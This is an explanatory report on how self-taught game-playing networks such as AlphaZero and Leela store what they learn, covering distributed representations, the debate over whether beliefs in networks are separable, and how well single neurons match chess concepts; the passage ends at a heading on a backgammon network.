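# How game-playing neural networks store what they learn, and why single neurons rarely reveal it

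## What a self-taught game network consists of

A game-playing neural network is a mathematical function that takes a position and returns an assessment, typically a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. The function contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them until the outputs become useful. The best-known example is the network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without studying human games. Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela, is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero.

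Self-taught game programs grew out of work on Go, a game for which nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from databases of recorded games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. AlphaZero extended the second method to chess. Nobody programmed chess strategy into it, so whatever it has learned about king safety or pawn structure must be stored in its weights, in a form that nobody chose. Finding where, and whether examining single units would reveal it, requires first knowing the network's parts.

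### The self-play loop

Training starts from random weights, so the first games are nonsense. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) write the network as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, p is a list of move probabilities, v is the expected result and θ is the full set of weights.

A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these outputs to look ahead. It runs 800 simulations for each move of a training game. Each simulation follows a path through a tree of possible continuations, favouring moves that earlier simulations seldom tried, that have a high probability in p, and that have led to good values. The network then evaluates the position at the end of the path. When the simulations are finished, the search converts the number of times it tried each move into proportions π, which are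 usually a better guide than p to which move to play.

The program picks its move from π and plays on. When the game ends it records the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Gradient descent, a procedure that shifts each weight slightly in whatever direction reduces the error, then fits the network to the outcome. The error has three terms:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

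Suppose a position has three sensible moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gives the position a value v of +0.2. The search runs 160, 560 and 80 simulations on the moves, so π is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The player to move goes on to lose, which counts as −1, so the value term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The move term is about 1.14, and it would fall to about 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. Gradient descent therefore lowers v and shifts probability towards the second move. The last term is a small penalty on large weights.

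For chess, Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 such steps with 4,096 positions in each, and the program played 44 million games against itself. Nothing in the error refers to a chess concept. The network isn't rewarded for having a unit that tracks king safety, or for keeping what it learns about pawns separate from what it learns about bishops, so any internal order is a by-product of training.

The search contains no learned weights. It is ordinary code (a tree, some counters and the rules of chess), and researchers who inspect AlphaZero usually leave it aside. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) left it out of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* because they wanted to study the intuitive side of AlphaZero's play, not its calculation.

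A game program's reported strength can depend on search as well as on its network. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against the chess program Stockfish while searching about 60,000 positions a second. The network alone is weaker. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a recent Leela network that chose its move after a single evaluation, without search. The network solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles, so its weights hold a great deal of tactical skill. But some of the full program's skill exists only in the search tree and can't be found by inspecting the network.

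### From the board to the move

AlphaZero's network receives the position as a stack of 8 × 8 grids. One grid marks the player's own bishops. In the starting position, with White to move, it has 1s on c1 and f1 and 0s everywhere else. Eleven more grids do the same for the other pieces of both sides, and two record whether the position has occurred before. The network gets these 14 grids for the current position and for each of the seven before it, plus seven grids for castling rights, colour and move counters. That makes 8 × 14 + 7 = 119 grids, or 7,616 numbers.

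Twenty layers follow. Each outputs 256 grids of 8 × 8 numbers, called channels, for a total of 16,384 numbers.

Each layer computes its values with convolutions. To compute the new value on e4 in one channel, the network takes the 3 × 3 block of squares around e4 in all 256 old channels, which gives 9 × 256 = 2,304 numbers. It multiplies each number by its own weight and adds up the products. For e5, it moves the block up one square and uses the same 2,304 weights. Each of the 256 new channels has its own set of weights, so one convolution has 256 × 2,304 = 589,824 weights, which all 64 squares share. If every new value had its own weight for every old value, the same step would need about 268 million weights.

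From layer 2 onwards each layer contains two convolutions, and the network adds their result to what came in. McGrath and colleagues give the formula

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

where zˡ is the set of 16,384 numbers after layer l, gˡ is the work of the two convolutions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (The network also cuts off anything above 15.) If a unit stands at 2.0 after layer 11 and layer 12 contributes −0.5, it stands at 1.5 afterwards. If layer 12 contributes −3, it stands at 0. Each layer thus edits a running sum, which later work on transformers calls the residual stream, and a unit in one layer tends to resemble the same unit in the layer before.

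Layers 2 to 20 have two convolutions each, 38 in total, which hold about 22.4 million weights. If layer 1 is a single convolution from the 119 input grids, it adds about 274,000 weights, bringing the total for all twenty layers to about 22.7 million. This count excludes a few small scaling parameters and the output stages.

A 3 × 3 block reaches only one square in each direction, so information crosses the board slowly. On the same assumption about layer 1, a piece on a1 cannot affect any unit on h8 until layer 4, after seven convolutions. Silver and colleagues concede in the 2017 paper that this design suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the board in one move.

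Two output stages, or heads, read the last layer. The policy head produces 73 numbers for each square, one for each way a piece could leave it: 56 for queen-like moves (eight directions, up to seven squares), 8 for knight moves and 9 for promotions to something other than a queen. That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 numbers. The program sets those for illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. The value head produces the single number v.

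### Neurons, concepts and directions

A neuron, or unit, in this network is one channel at one square, for instance channel 37 on e4. Its activation is its value for a particular position. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every position. What AlphaZero has learned is in its roughly 23 million weights. For each position, those weights produce 327,680 activations at the ends of the network's twenty layers. Most researchers study these activations because they are easier to work with than the weights.

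McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function, specified in advance by people, that assigns a number to a position. In their simplest example, the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference in pawns or a score for how freely the pieces can move. The definition does not refer to the network, so it leaves open whether the network represents the bishop pair. In this report, a feature is a property that the network does represent, whether or not chess players have a name for it.

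The most convenient arrangement would be a single neuron that is active only when the player has the bishop pair, but the information can also be spread across neurons. For example, two neurons might have activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) in two positions with the bishop pair, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) in two positions without it. The first neuron's activation is 3 or 1 with the pair and 2 or 0 without it, so no cut-off separates the cases, and the same is true of the second. But the sum of the two activations is 4 with the pair and 2 without it.

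A weighted combination of a layer's neuron activations is a direction in the space of activations. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. In AlphaZero, a direction can combine up to 16,384 neurons in a layer. A linear probe is used to find a direction that predicts a given concept.

### How Leela's transformer differs

Leela's stronger recent networks are transformers, the design behind language models. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies one of these, BT4. BT4 represents a position as 64 tokens, one for each square, each a long list of numbers. Two kinds of module take turns adding to these lists.

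Attention carries information between squares. The module computes a score for each pair of squares and converts the scores into proportions that sum to 1. It then uses those proportions to mix information from the other squares and adds the result to each square. Attention can link distant squares directly, as in a position Monroe and colleagues show where it links a white rook on c1 to a pinned black knight on c5. The other module, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each square separately and uses the same weights on all 64.

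Leela-CF, the Leela network described by Monroe and colleagues, has 191 million weights in 15 layers. Each square is represented by a list of 1,024 numbers, and each MLP has 1,536 hidden units. In papers on transformers, "neuron" usually means one of these hidden units across all squares, which is closer to a channel in AlphaZero's terms. The policy head also differs from AlphaZero's. It scores each move by combining the list for the square the piece leaves with the list for the square it enters, which gives a 64 × 64 table of scores, with some extra entries for promotions.

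### What a readable evaluation looks like

For decades the strongest chess programs evaluated positions with formulas that people had written. Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat, was one of these programs, though later versions of Stockfish use a neural network. Silver and colleagues (2017) describe Stockfish 8's evaluation as a weighted sum, v = φ(s)·w. Each entry of φ is a feature that a programmer defined, such as material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety or the bishop pair. Each entry of w is how much that feature counts, which the developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

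Suppose material contributes +1.0 to the score, mobility +0.3 and king safety −0.6, for a total of +0.7. Deleting the king safety term raises the total to +1.3 and leaves the other terms unchanged. Stockfish 8's source code is open, so anyone can read the function that scores king safety. McGrath and colleagues used Stockfish 8's published sub-functions, including one named king_safety, as ready-made definitions of concepts to look for in AlphaZero.

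I don't think learning is what makes AlphaZero hard to interpret, judging by a predecessor that Silver and colleagues mention.

Meep, an earlier chess program, also started from random weights and trained by self-play, and it beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. Unlike AlphaZero, it evaluated positions with a weighted sum of handcrafted features, so every weight it learned had a known meaning.

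A deep network can let the value of any feature depend on everything else on the board. In a plain weighted sum, the bishop pair is worth the same in every position unless a programmer adds a term for the exception. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues point to games in which AlphaZero gave up pieces for long-term advantage, and suggest that its evaluation is more fluid and context-dependent than the rule-based kind. However, the value the network gives to a feature can't be looked up in a line of code.

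### Other networks, and three claims

Much of the evidence about how such networks store what they learn comes from relatives of AlphaZero that did not teach themselves.

| Network | Input | Training games |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Board, as 119 grids | Its own self-play |
| Leela BT4 | Board, as 64 square tokens | Leela's self-play |
| Leela-CF | Board, as 64 square tokens | Self-play of an earlier Leela network |
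| Maia-3 | Board, as 64 square tokens, plus both players' ratings | Recorded human blitz games from the website Lichess |
| Chess-GPT | Moves so far, as text | Recorded human games from Lichess |
| Othello-GPT | Moves so far | Random legal games of Othello; another version used championship games |

These differences affect what one can expect to find in each network. Representing typical human mistakes would help Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built to predict the moves of human players. A network trained on random Othello games would benefit from representing the board and the rules, but not good strategy. Chess-GPT and Othello-GPT receive only the moves, so they must have learned any representation of the board from those.

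People often make three claims about these networks together. One is that each piece of knowledge is spread over many weights, and each weight contributes to many pieces of knowledge. Stockfish 8, by contrast, has a separate term for king safety.

Another claim is that the activations of single units rarely match single concepts. Lin and colleagues write that in Leela "individual neurons are uninterpretable". The claim about activations does not follow from the claim about weights, because a neuron with 2,304 incoming weights could still be active in exactly those positions where the player has the bishop pair. McGrath and colleagues cite an image classifier in which single neurons correspond to mountain tops or snow, so each network has to be checked separately.

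The last claim, that inspecting a network unit by unit therefore fails, needs more support than the other two. A unit that matches no concept in the chess books may still follow a rule that someone can find and state.

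## What it means for knowledge to be spread across the weights

The idea of distributed knowledge is decades older than AlphaZero. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with the simplest alternative, a local scheme that gives each item its own unit. In a distributed scheme, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items.

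That definition concerns activations, but they describe storage in the weights in much the same way. A pattern that isn't active does not exist anywhere in the network, but the network can recreate it because training has adjusted the connections between units. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular pattern is kept.

Distributed storage means that each item of knowledge depends on many weights and each weight affects many items. One can check both conditions by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording how much each of the network's answers changes.

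The philosopher Tim van Gelder thought that distribution depended on items sharing weights or units. His thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), defined it as the representation of several contents over the same space. His 1991 analysis required more than the use of many units per item. The LibreTexts chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* explains that a mental image would pass that weaker test because it extends over many neurons in the brain, yet few people would call it distributed in the relevant sense. Van Gelder also accepted that sharing comes in degrees. He called this sharing superposition, a term that neural network researchers now use more narrowly, for a layer that represents more features than it has units.

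Whether a representation counts as distributed also depends on which items it represents. AlphaZero's input is a distributed representation of the position by the 1986 definition, because many input units together describe one position, and a single unit, such as the one for a bishop on c1, is active in many positions. Yet each unit has a clear meaning on its own. Olah (2023) calls this composition in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*. In his example, one neuron for "green" and another for "square" together represent a green square. So a network's single neurons may be readable even if it represents whole positions in distributed form.

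### Three answers in four weights

Suppose a layer of four units codes three types of position as follows:

- Type A: (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, with a correct answer of 1
- Type B: (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, with a correct answer of −1
- Type C: (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, with a correct answer of 3

The output is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a weight. The weights (1.5, −1.5, 2.5, −0.5) give all three answers. For type A the sum is 0.75 − 0.75 + 1.25 − 0.25 = 1. For type C it is 0.75 + 0.75 + 1.25 + 0.25 = 3.

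No single weight stores any of the answers. Setting the first weight to zero lowers all three answers by 0.75, to 0.25, −1.75 and 2.25. To raise the answer for type A from 1 to 2, gradient descent adds 0.5 to each of the four weights, which makes them (2, −1, 3, 0). The answers for B and C stay at −1 and 3.

They don't change because the three patterns are orthogonal, meaning that if you multiply any two of them entry by entry, the products sum to zero. Hinton and colleagues point out that orthogonal patterns prevent interference completely but also prevent generalization. If you learn that chimpanzees like onions, you will probably think it more likely that gorillas like them too. A network makes the same adjustment automatically when its patterns for the two animals overlap.

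Another type, D, coded (1, 1, 1, −1)/2, overlaps in this way with each of the others. The original weights give D an answer of 1.5, although nobody has trained the network on it. Raising the answer for A by 1 raises the answer for D by 0.5, which is useful if the two types have similar values.

If the right answer for D is 0.5, the overlap causes errors. A training step that lowers D's answer from 1.5 to 0.5 also lowers the answers for A, B and C by 0.5 each. Repeatedly training on all four types in turn corrects these errors and moves the weights toward (2.5, −2.5, 1.5, 0.5), which give 1, −1, 3 and 0.5. Four weights can't also fit a fifth type, except by luck.

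Distributed storage is easy to confuse with keeping copies, because both can protect a network against damage. The table shows four ways to store the answers for A, B and C.

| Arrangement | Weights | Effect of setting one weight to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One per type: 1, −1, 3 | One answer becomes 0 |
| Many weights per item, no sharing | Two per type, each holding half the answer | One answer halves |
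| Copies | Two per type, each holding the full answer; the output uses whichever is further from zero | None |
| Distributed | Four, shared by all three types | All three answers change |

With only four weights, distributed storage is fragile. Suppose instead that the patterns have 10,000 entries of 1/100 or −1/100 and training builds the weights in the same way. No weight then contributes more than 0.0005 to any answer, so losing one barely changes any answer, even though the network contains no spare copy of anything.

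### Why gradient descent stores things this way

In the example, gradient descent changes each weight by the product of the step size, the error and the activation that the weight multiplies. The four weights start at zero, and the step size is 1. Training on type A changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), then training on B changes them to (0, 0, 1, 1), and then training on C changes them to (1.5, −1.5, 2.5, −0.5). Every step changes all four weights because all four units are active.

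Adding 1 to only the first and last weights would also raise A's answer by 1 without changing B's or C's. Gradient descent doesn't find this simpler edit because it changes each weight by an amount that depends on the activations, not on how many weights have to change.

A more general argument runs as follows:

1. Gradient descent changes each weight according to how strongly that weight affects the error.
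2. In any one position, a large share of the weights affect the output.
3. So each training position changes many weights, and many positions change each weight.
4. The error scores only moves and outcomes, and nothing in it rewards the network for keeping items apart.
5. So the trained network stores each item in many weights, and many items in each weight.

AlphaZero trained on about 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. Hinton and colleagues explain how a network can absorb so many lessons without each one erasing the last. Learning a pattern changes a very large number of weights very slightly. These changes add up for that pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones.

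In a local scheme, each new concept needs a spare unit with the right connections. If a million units each connect at random to 10,000 others, the chance that at least one of them connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million.

Premise 2 depends on how many units are active. When ReLU sets a unit to zero in some position, the unit passes nothing on, and the error from that position doesn't change the weights into or out of it. Suppose one hidden unit is active only for type A and another only for type B. Training on A then changes none of the weights used for B, so the two answers stay in separate weights. The fewer units are active in each position, the closer a network can come to this separation.

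AlphaZero is less likely to store what it learns separately in this way, because it uses each convolutional weight on all 64 squares. Each weight connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next, and it stays the same during training only if no error reaches it through any of those squares. An error from the kingside may therefore change a weight that does nothing useful on the queenside.

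The step from 3 to 5 is the weakest part of the argument, because a position can contribute to a weight's update without storing anything in that weight. Suppose the network trains on two positions at once, coded (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1, −1), and the correct answer to both is 2. Starting from zero, the first position contributes a change of (2, 2, 2, 2) and the second a change of (2, −2, −2, −2). The average is (2, 0, 0, 0), which gives both answers exactly. Both positions contributed changes to all four weights, but the changes to the last three cancelled. The network could store the answer in the first weight alone because the first unit already carried the relevant information.

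Premise 4 leaves out the penalty on large weights, c‖θ‖², which is also part of AlphaZero's training loss. Suppose four units always have an activation of 1, and their weighted sum should be 1. One weight of 1 or four weights of 0.25 would both produce that output, but the squared weights add up to 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the penalty favours spreading the weight across all four units.

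But most routes through a deep network pass through several weights, and a route contributes their product. With two weights per route, the penalty is 2 for one route contributing 1 (two weights of 1) and also 2 for four separate routes contributing 0.25 each (eight weights of 0.5). With three weights per route, the penalty is 3 for the single route and about 4.8 for the four routes, so it favours concentration. Real routes share weights with one another, which makes it hard to say whether the penalty favours concentration or spreading in AlphaZero. The penalty also shrinks any weight that doesn't help to reduce the error.

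Some networks develop specialised parts during training without being directly rewarded for it. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) notes that modular structure has emerged spontaneously in some non-language networks, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same in language models.

LibreTexts describes a more direct test, which Medler, Dawson and Kingstone published in 2005. They trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem, worked out how local each unit's function was, and then disabled the units one at a time. Disabling units with more local functions caused more severe and more specific damage.

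Hinton and colleagues expected distributed patterns to occur inside specialised modules. AlphaZero's architecture imposes one such division, because the weights in its value head can't affect its move probabilities.

A chess network could hardly avoid using many weights per item. A single weight only multiplies one number by another, so any concept that depends on several squares needs several weights, however the network was trained. It is less certain that each weight serves many items. This is reasonable to expect of AlphaZero, given its shared weights and billions of training examples, but the argument doesn't establish how many items a typical weight serves.

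### What self-play adds

AlphaZero learns through self-play, without human judgement in its training targets. No label ties any of its units to a chess concept, so there is no particular reason for the units to match the concepts in chess books.

Records of human games don't contain such labels either. They give the moves and the result, with no note that, for example, White won because of the bishops. Maia-3 and Chess-GPT, which learned from human games, were also trained by gradient descent, so the argument above applies to them. Human games may still make a network more likely to learn human concepts, because the players who chose the moves think in those concepts. That would affect which features the network learns, but it wouldn't give each feature its own weight.

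We can separate learning by self-play from storing knowledge across many weights by looking at two much smaller systems. One of them, Meep, the earlier chess program with handcrafted features, learned by self-play and still had readable weights.

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes a small network, Network A, trained on 16 sentences that people had labelled true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units, one output unit and 68 weights. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also answered correctly on two facts outside its training set, that cats have legs and that cats do not have scales. Although people had chosen every sentence and supplied every answer, Ramsey and colleagues found no part of the network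 that stood for any one sentence.

### Can one stored belief cause an output?

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to make a point about human beliefs. The common-sense view is that beliefs are separate states that have content, cause behaviour, and can be gained or lost one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity.

In one of their examples, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. According to common sense, there is a fact about whether he inferred this from the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both.

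Ramsey and colleagues argue that the same question makes no sense for Network A, because many weights and hidden units help produce its answer to any sentence, and each also carries information about many other sentences. They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and the researchers could not match the differences to the added sentence.

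They conclude that if networks of this kind are the right account of human memory, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist. The parallel claim about chess would be that nobody can say whether AlphaZero's knowledge of the bishop pair or its knowledge of king safety caused a particular move.

One objection is that a belief might be a pattern of activations. "Dogs have fur" produces the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12) on Network A's four hidden units, and each sentence has its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last for years, while the pattern exists only as long as the sentence is at the input. AlphaZero's activations also last only as long as their input is present.

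Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, gives the best reply. She accepts that such a network has no separate part for each proposition, but argues that the representation of a proposition may still have effects unless only separate parts can be causes. Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for that restriction. She compares the representation to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which causes the disease even though its chemical structure may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry.

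The four-weight example supports her. Its weights are the sum of three parts:

- A: (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- B: (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5)
- C: (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5)

Removing B's part leaves (2, −1, 2, −1), and these weights give the answers 1, 0 and 3. The edit changed every weight, but the network lost only B.

The parts also behave as Clouseau's beliefs should. When the network receives type A, all four weights are active, but A's part contributes 1 to the answer while the parts for B and C contribute nothing. For type D, the three parts contribute 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, so all three are causes of the answer, to different degrees. Forster and Saidel, in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994), likewise offered a counterexample to the idea that when connections are active, everything they encode must be active too.

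A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could fairly say that the three orthogonal patterns in this example are just a local code after a rotation, which Olah mentions as a trivial kind of distributed representation. (Whether a rotation is trivial in a real network depends on whether the architecture gives single units a special role, known as a privileged basis.) The example is still relevant because someone who inspected the weights one by one would find no item stored in any of them, and would be wrong to conclude that the network had no separable items.

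Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a hidden encoding would seriously undermine their argument, but say their critics must show that one is likely. That is hard to do for a chess network. The three parts were easy to find here only because the patterns were known in advance. Without that knowledge, four weights can be split into three parts in endlessly many ways, and in a deep network the contributions of different parts don't simply add up, because ReLU cuts some of them off. Egan's reply makes it possible that AlphaZero's knowledge of the bishop pair is a distinct cause of its moves, but to establish that it is, someone would have to split the real weights into parts and test them.

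Researchers have turned part of this dispute into an experiment on language models. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) sets out tests for changing a single belief in a model. Beliefs that follow from it should also change, while unrelated beliefs should stay the same.

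## What single neurons in chess networks respond to

A single neuron may match a chess concept no matter how the network spreads its knowledge across its weights. Testing for a match requires a standard for what counts as one.

### Three tests for a neuron's meaning

Someone who says that a neuron stands for a concept is making three claims at once:

- Coverage: the neuron is active when the concept holds.
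- Selectivity: the neuron is inactive when the concept does not hold.
- Use: the neuron affects the network's output, and does so because the concept holds.

Coverage and selectivity can be measured by counting positions. Suppose the player to move has the bishop pair in 400 of 1,000 positions. Coverage, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of those 400 positions in which the neuron is active. Selectivity, which they call precision, is the share of the neuron's active positions in which the player has the pair. Testing whether the network uses the neuron requires an intervention such as ablation, which means setting the neuron's activation to zero or to its average and measuring how the output changes.

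The table gives results for four invented neurons.

| Neuron | Active with the pair (of 400) | Active without it (of 600) | Coverage | Selectivity | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 400 | 250 | 100% | 62% | Changes |
| Q | 40 | 0 | 10% | 100% | Changes |
| R | 400 | 0 | 100% | 100% | Stays the same |
| S | 400 | 0 | 100% | 100% | Changes |

Neuron P responds to the light-squared bishop, which every player with the bishop pair has. Neuron Q responds only to the bishop pair, and only when very few pawns remain, so it misses nine pairs out of ten. Neuron R responds exactly when a player has the pair, but the later layers don't use its output.

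S seems to pass every test, but it might be active whenever the player has at least two bishops. Two bishops can stand on the same colour only after a pawn promotes to a bishop, which almost never happens, so ordinary games can't show whether S responds to "two bishops" or "the bishop pair". To find out, you would have to set up a position with two light-squared bishops and check whether S stays active. McGrath and colleagues make the same point about larger components of AlphaZero, writing that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input.

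High selectivity is harder to reach for rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active in 95% of the positions where a concept holds and in 5% of the others. If the concept holds in half of all positions, the neuron's selectivity is 95%. If it holds in one position in a hundred, as a tactical pattern might, the selectivity falls to 16%, even though the neuron is just as reliable.

Activations also vary in strength, so the counts depend on a cut-off. Lin and colleagues measured precision and recall for components they extracted from Leela, counting a component as active on a square only when its activation was above 10% of its maximum. Some of these components are even more lopsided than Q. One that they interpret as marking the square a piece is about to leave has a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 1.7%.

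Ablating (removing) a neuron that is often active may harm the output in many kinds of positions, so harm alone doesn't show that the neuron matters because it represents the concept. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Wen, 2025) therefore compared the harm to predictions of moves along the tested pattern with the harm along control patterns. A lack of harm doesn't rule out that the neuron represents the concept, since other neurons may carry the same information.

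The presence of information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well probes recover a concept from a game-playing network and how important the concept is to the network.

### Units at e4 in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues examined single units in AlphaZero by measuring which pieces, on which squares, tend to accompany a high activation. For each unit and each input they computed the covariance

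cov(zᵢ, x) = E[zᵢx] − E[zᵢ]E[x]

where zᵢ is the unit's activation, x is 1 if a particular piece stands on a particular square and 0 if not, and E is the average over 1.4 million randomly selected positions from grandmaster games.

The covariance between a unit's activation and an input that is always 0 or 1 equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the unit's average activation with the piece and without it, where p is the share of positions that have the piece. If a black pawn stands on e5 in 20% of positions, and the unit averages 4 with the pawn and 1 without it, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48. If a white queen stands on e5 in 1% of positions, and the unit averages 13 with the queen and 1 without it, the covariance is about 0.12. The unit responds four times as strongly to the queen, but the pawn has the higher covariance because it is more common.

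Many other studies examine how an activation would change if an input changed slightly. McGrath and colleagues avoided this method because nearly all of AlphaZero's inputs are 0 or 1, and the network has never processed a position where the input for a bishop on c1 is a fraction such as 1/3.

A chessboard diagram shows the results. Each piece appears on each square with an opacity that depends on the covariance between the unit's activation and the presence of that piece on that square, scaled so that the strongest covariance is fully opaque. The board is always shown from the point of view of the player to move, who is drawn as White.

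Most of the example units are at e4. Unit (5,4,10) is on the fifth file and the fourth rank, in channel 10. The layer 1 examples are the first 15 of the 256 channels at e4, an arbitrary choice. These units mainly respond to groups of pieces on the nine squares centered on e4, as one would expect after a 3 × 3 convolution.

A few units in layer 1 respond to pieces that share a way of moving. One is active when a bishop or queen is on f3, and another when an opposing rook or queen is on e5. Bishops and queens both move diagonally, so a single description covers the first unit even though it responds to two kinds of piece.

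Unit (5,4,91) is harder to describe. It responds to a bishop or queen on d5 and to a rook or queen on e3, which McGrath and colleagues count as two patterns. All of these pieces attack e4, the unit's own square, from an adjacent square. A bishop on f3 or a rook on e5 would do the same, but the reported pattern includes neither, so attacks on e4 may not fully explain the unit's response. The unit might represent two separate things, or part of a broader concept that several units share.

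McGrath and colleagues also followed two of the e4 units through all 20 layers. In layer 1, unit (5,4,10) responds to opposing central pawns, and its covariances stay much the same up to layer 20. They suggest that a network would carry such information forward because the policy head has to give probability to legal moves, which requires the positions of the pieces.

In the early layers, unit (5,4,8) responds to an opposing light-squared bishop in the centre, later to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3, which attacks e4. Enough edits to the running sum can replace the original signal. The name (5,4,8) refers to 20 different neurons that share a place in the grid, so a label for it is incomplete without a layer number.

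### What covariance leaves open

A unit's activation can covary with a piece that has no effect on it. In layer 1, unit (5,4,6) responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 when the six squares in front of them are empty, but the picture of what it covaries with also shows rooks on a1 and a8. The unit receives no input from those squares. McGrath and colleagues explain that the pattern occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are usually still on their starting squares.

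We can rule out the rooks because the 3 × 3 block around e4 doesn't reach the corners. In the later layers every square can affect every unit, so we can't rule out a spurious link this way. The knight on c3 may activate unit (5,4,8) in the last layers, or it may simply tend to be there when something else activates the unit.

Covariance also relates a unit's activation to only one piece at a time, so it can't show how pieces combine. Suppose pieces A and B each appear in half of all positions, independently, and a unit's activation is either 2 or 0.

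| The unit is active when | Covariance with A | Covariance with B |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces are present | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At least one is present | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exactly one is present | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows would give identical pictures, even though one unit requires both pieces and the other requires only one. In the last row, the pieces completely determine the activation, but the picture would be blank.

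The pictures leave out negative covariances, so they show which pieces go with a high activation but not which pieces suppress it. They also show only pieces on squares, so they can only suggest labels that describe arrangements of pieces. A unit that tracked king safety might appear as a faint scatter of pieces near the king and go unrecognised.

On the three tests, the study gives some evidence about what accompanies a unit's activity, but it reports no ablations and no figures for coverage or selectivity. Neuron P, which follows one bishop, would covary positively and clearly with that bishop, and to some extent with that side's other bishop. The units shown are a tiny fraction of the 16,384 in each layer, and McGrath and colleagues don't estimate how many of the rest are readable.

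They describe AlphaZero's 16,384 activations together as a distributed encoding of many concepts, rather than treating each unit as a chess concept. They recovered such concepts with probes that read whole layers. They leave open how piece patterns in single units add up to a concept like mobility.

### Three players rate Leela's neurons

Lin and colleagues asked three chess players, with Elo ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, to score components of Leela BT4 independently. The players rated each component from 1 to 5 on how consistent its activations were and, separately, on how complex its pattern seemed.

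The players rated neurons from Leela's MLPs and features from two kinds of auxiliary network, transcoders and sparse attention modules. Transcoders approximate an MLP using a few active features at a time, and sparse attention modules do the same for attention.

| Component | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Sparse-attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |

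To keep the comparison blind, Lin and colleagues made the three kinds look alike by hiding the part of the display that shows which squares a sparse-attention feature draws on. They think these features would be easier to interpret with the full display, so 3.73 may be an underestimate.

A gap of more than two points on a five-point scale is large and supports the view that Leela's neurons are harder to read than the transcoder features. It doesn't quite support Lin and colleagues' stronger claim that individual neurons are uninterpretable, because the average can be low even if a minority of neurons are readable. If one neuron in five scored 5 and the others averaged 1.3, the overall average would still be about 2.05.

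The low complexity score could mean that the players saw simple patterns in the neurons, such as the presence of a pawn, or that they saw no pattern they could rate as complex.

Three raters make a small panel, especially when they range from casual player to strong club player. The paper doesn't report how many components they rated or how closely they agreed, so we can't tell how much the averages would change with a different panel. Lin and colleagues were also comparing their own method with the neurons it was meant to improve on. Blind rating guards against raters favouring the new method, but the choice of components or the way they were displayed could still happen to suit it.

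A neuron's meaning also depends on more than consistency. A neuron like Q would score high because all its activations fit the same description, even though it misses most of the cases that fit that description. A neuron like R would also score well, even though the network doesn't use it. The ratings therefore mostly measure selectivity. They reflect coverage a little, and they don't measure whether the network uses the neuron.

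### The backgammon network that came first

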